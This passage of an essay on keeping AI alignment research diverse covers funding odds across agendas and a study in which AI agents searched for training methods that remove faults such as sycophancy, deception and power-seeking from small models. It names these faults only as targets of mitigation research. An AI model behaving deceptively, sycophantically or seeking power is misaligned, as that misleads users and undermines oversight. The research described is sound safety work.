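Christiano also argues that if every project with similar resources were as promising as ARC, some of the gambles would succeed. Ten independent projects with a 10% chance each would give a 65% chance of at least one success. If researchers are too optimistic about their own work and each project's true chance is 5%, the chance of at least one success falls to 40%. If all ten depend on the same assumption, it could be as low as that of a single project. Funders therefore need to find out what would make several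 of their grants fail at once, which they can't learn by counting the agendas they support.

*How should we promote transient diversity in science?* suggests using funding bodies to coordinate research topics and requiring companies to share their research. Alignment has few large funders, so coordination should be fairly easy. But a few people's mistaken judgement could then remove an agenda from the whole field.

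### Automated exploration

With AI agents, some kinds of exploration now take much less human work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study done through Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten faults, such as sycophancy and deception, out of small language models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. For each idea, an agent wrote the code, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score on public benchmarks. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

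Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea in 6.4 hours on average. Running five agents for that long costs roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each and excluding GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. A method could also pass the check on general abilities even if its score on following instructions fell by around ten percentage points.

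If automation cut the test in the bandit example from a year to a week, exploring would be worthwhile even with only 11 days left. But the agents need a benchmark to work towards, and Chen and colleagues contrast their task with problems that have no reliable benchmark, such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Automation could therefore draw researchers towards agendas that are easy to measure, even if the neglected ones matter more. Christiano expects AI to remain weak at conceptual research for a while, although ARC is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its own work as possible.

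More experiments also don't guarantee more variety. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following one well-known paper. For power-seeking, 95% trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the agents did as well or better on the benchmarks. In a separate test using simulated conversations, the novel method was much better for power-seeking and worse for sycophancy. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers made no clear difference.

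Communication seemed to help these agents. When they could no longer read one another's results, their score on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, though the researchers ran each version only once. This is consistent with Rosenstock's finding that isolation helps little when evidence is plentiful. But laboratories that all get their ideas from a few similar models may still test much the same things.

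### Too fast or too slow

Agendas should turn over at different rates because their tests take different amounts of time. Comparing an SAE with a linear probe might take weeks, while finding out whether a mathematical theory of agency leads to a safe design could take many years. As timelines shorten, newcomers should be less willing to join agendas with slow tests, even if those agendas have produced no bad results.

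Turnover is too fast when people leave before they could have learned whether the work was succeeding. The early end of OpenAI's Superalignment team is one example. Turnover is also too fast when the last capable team leaves an agenda that still has a reasonable chance of succeeding, because that team adds far more than one of many teams on a popular agenda.

Turnover is too slow when nobody runs an easy test, or when people keep joining a crowded agenda without asking what one more team would add. Both happened with SAEs in 2024. Dozens of people still worked on them after DeepMind withdrew, so the field was unlikely to lose the idea and had more to gain from testing it sooner. Side-effect penalties carry the opposite risk, because new models could make the idea practical when nobody is around to try it.
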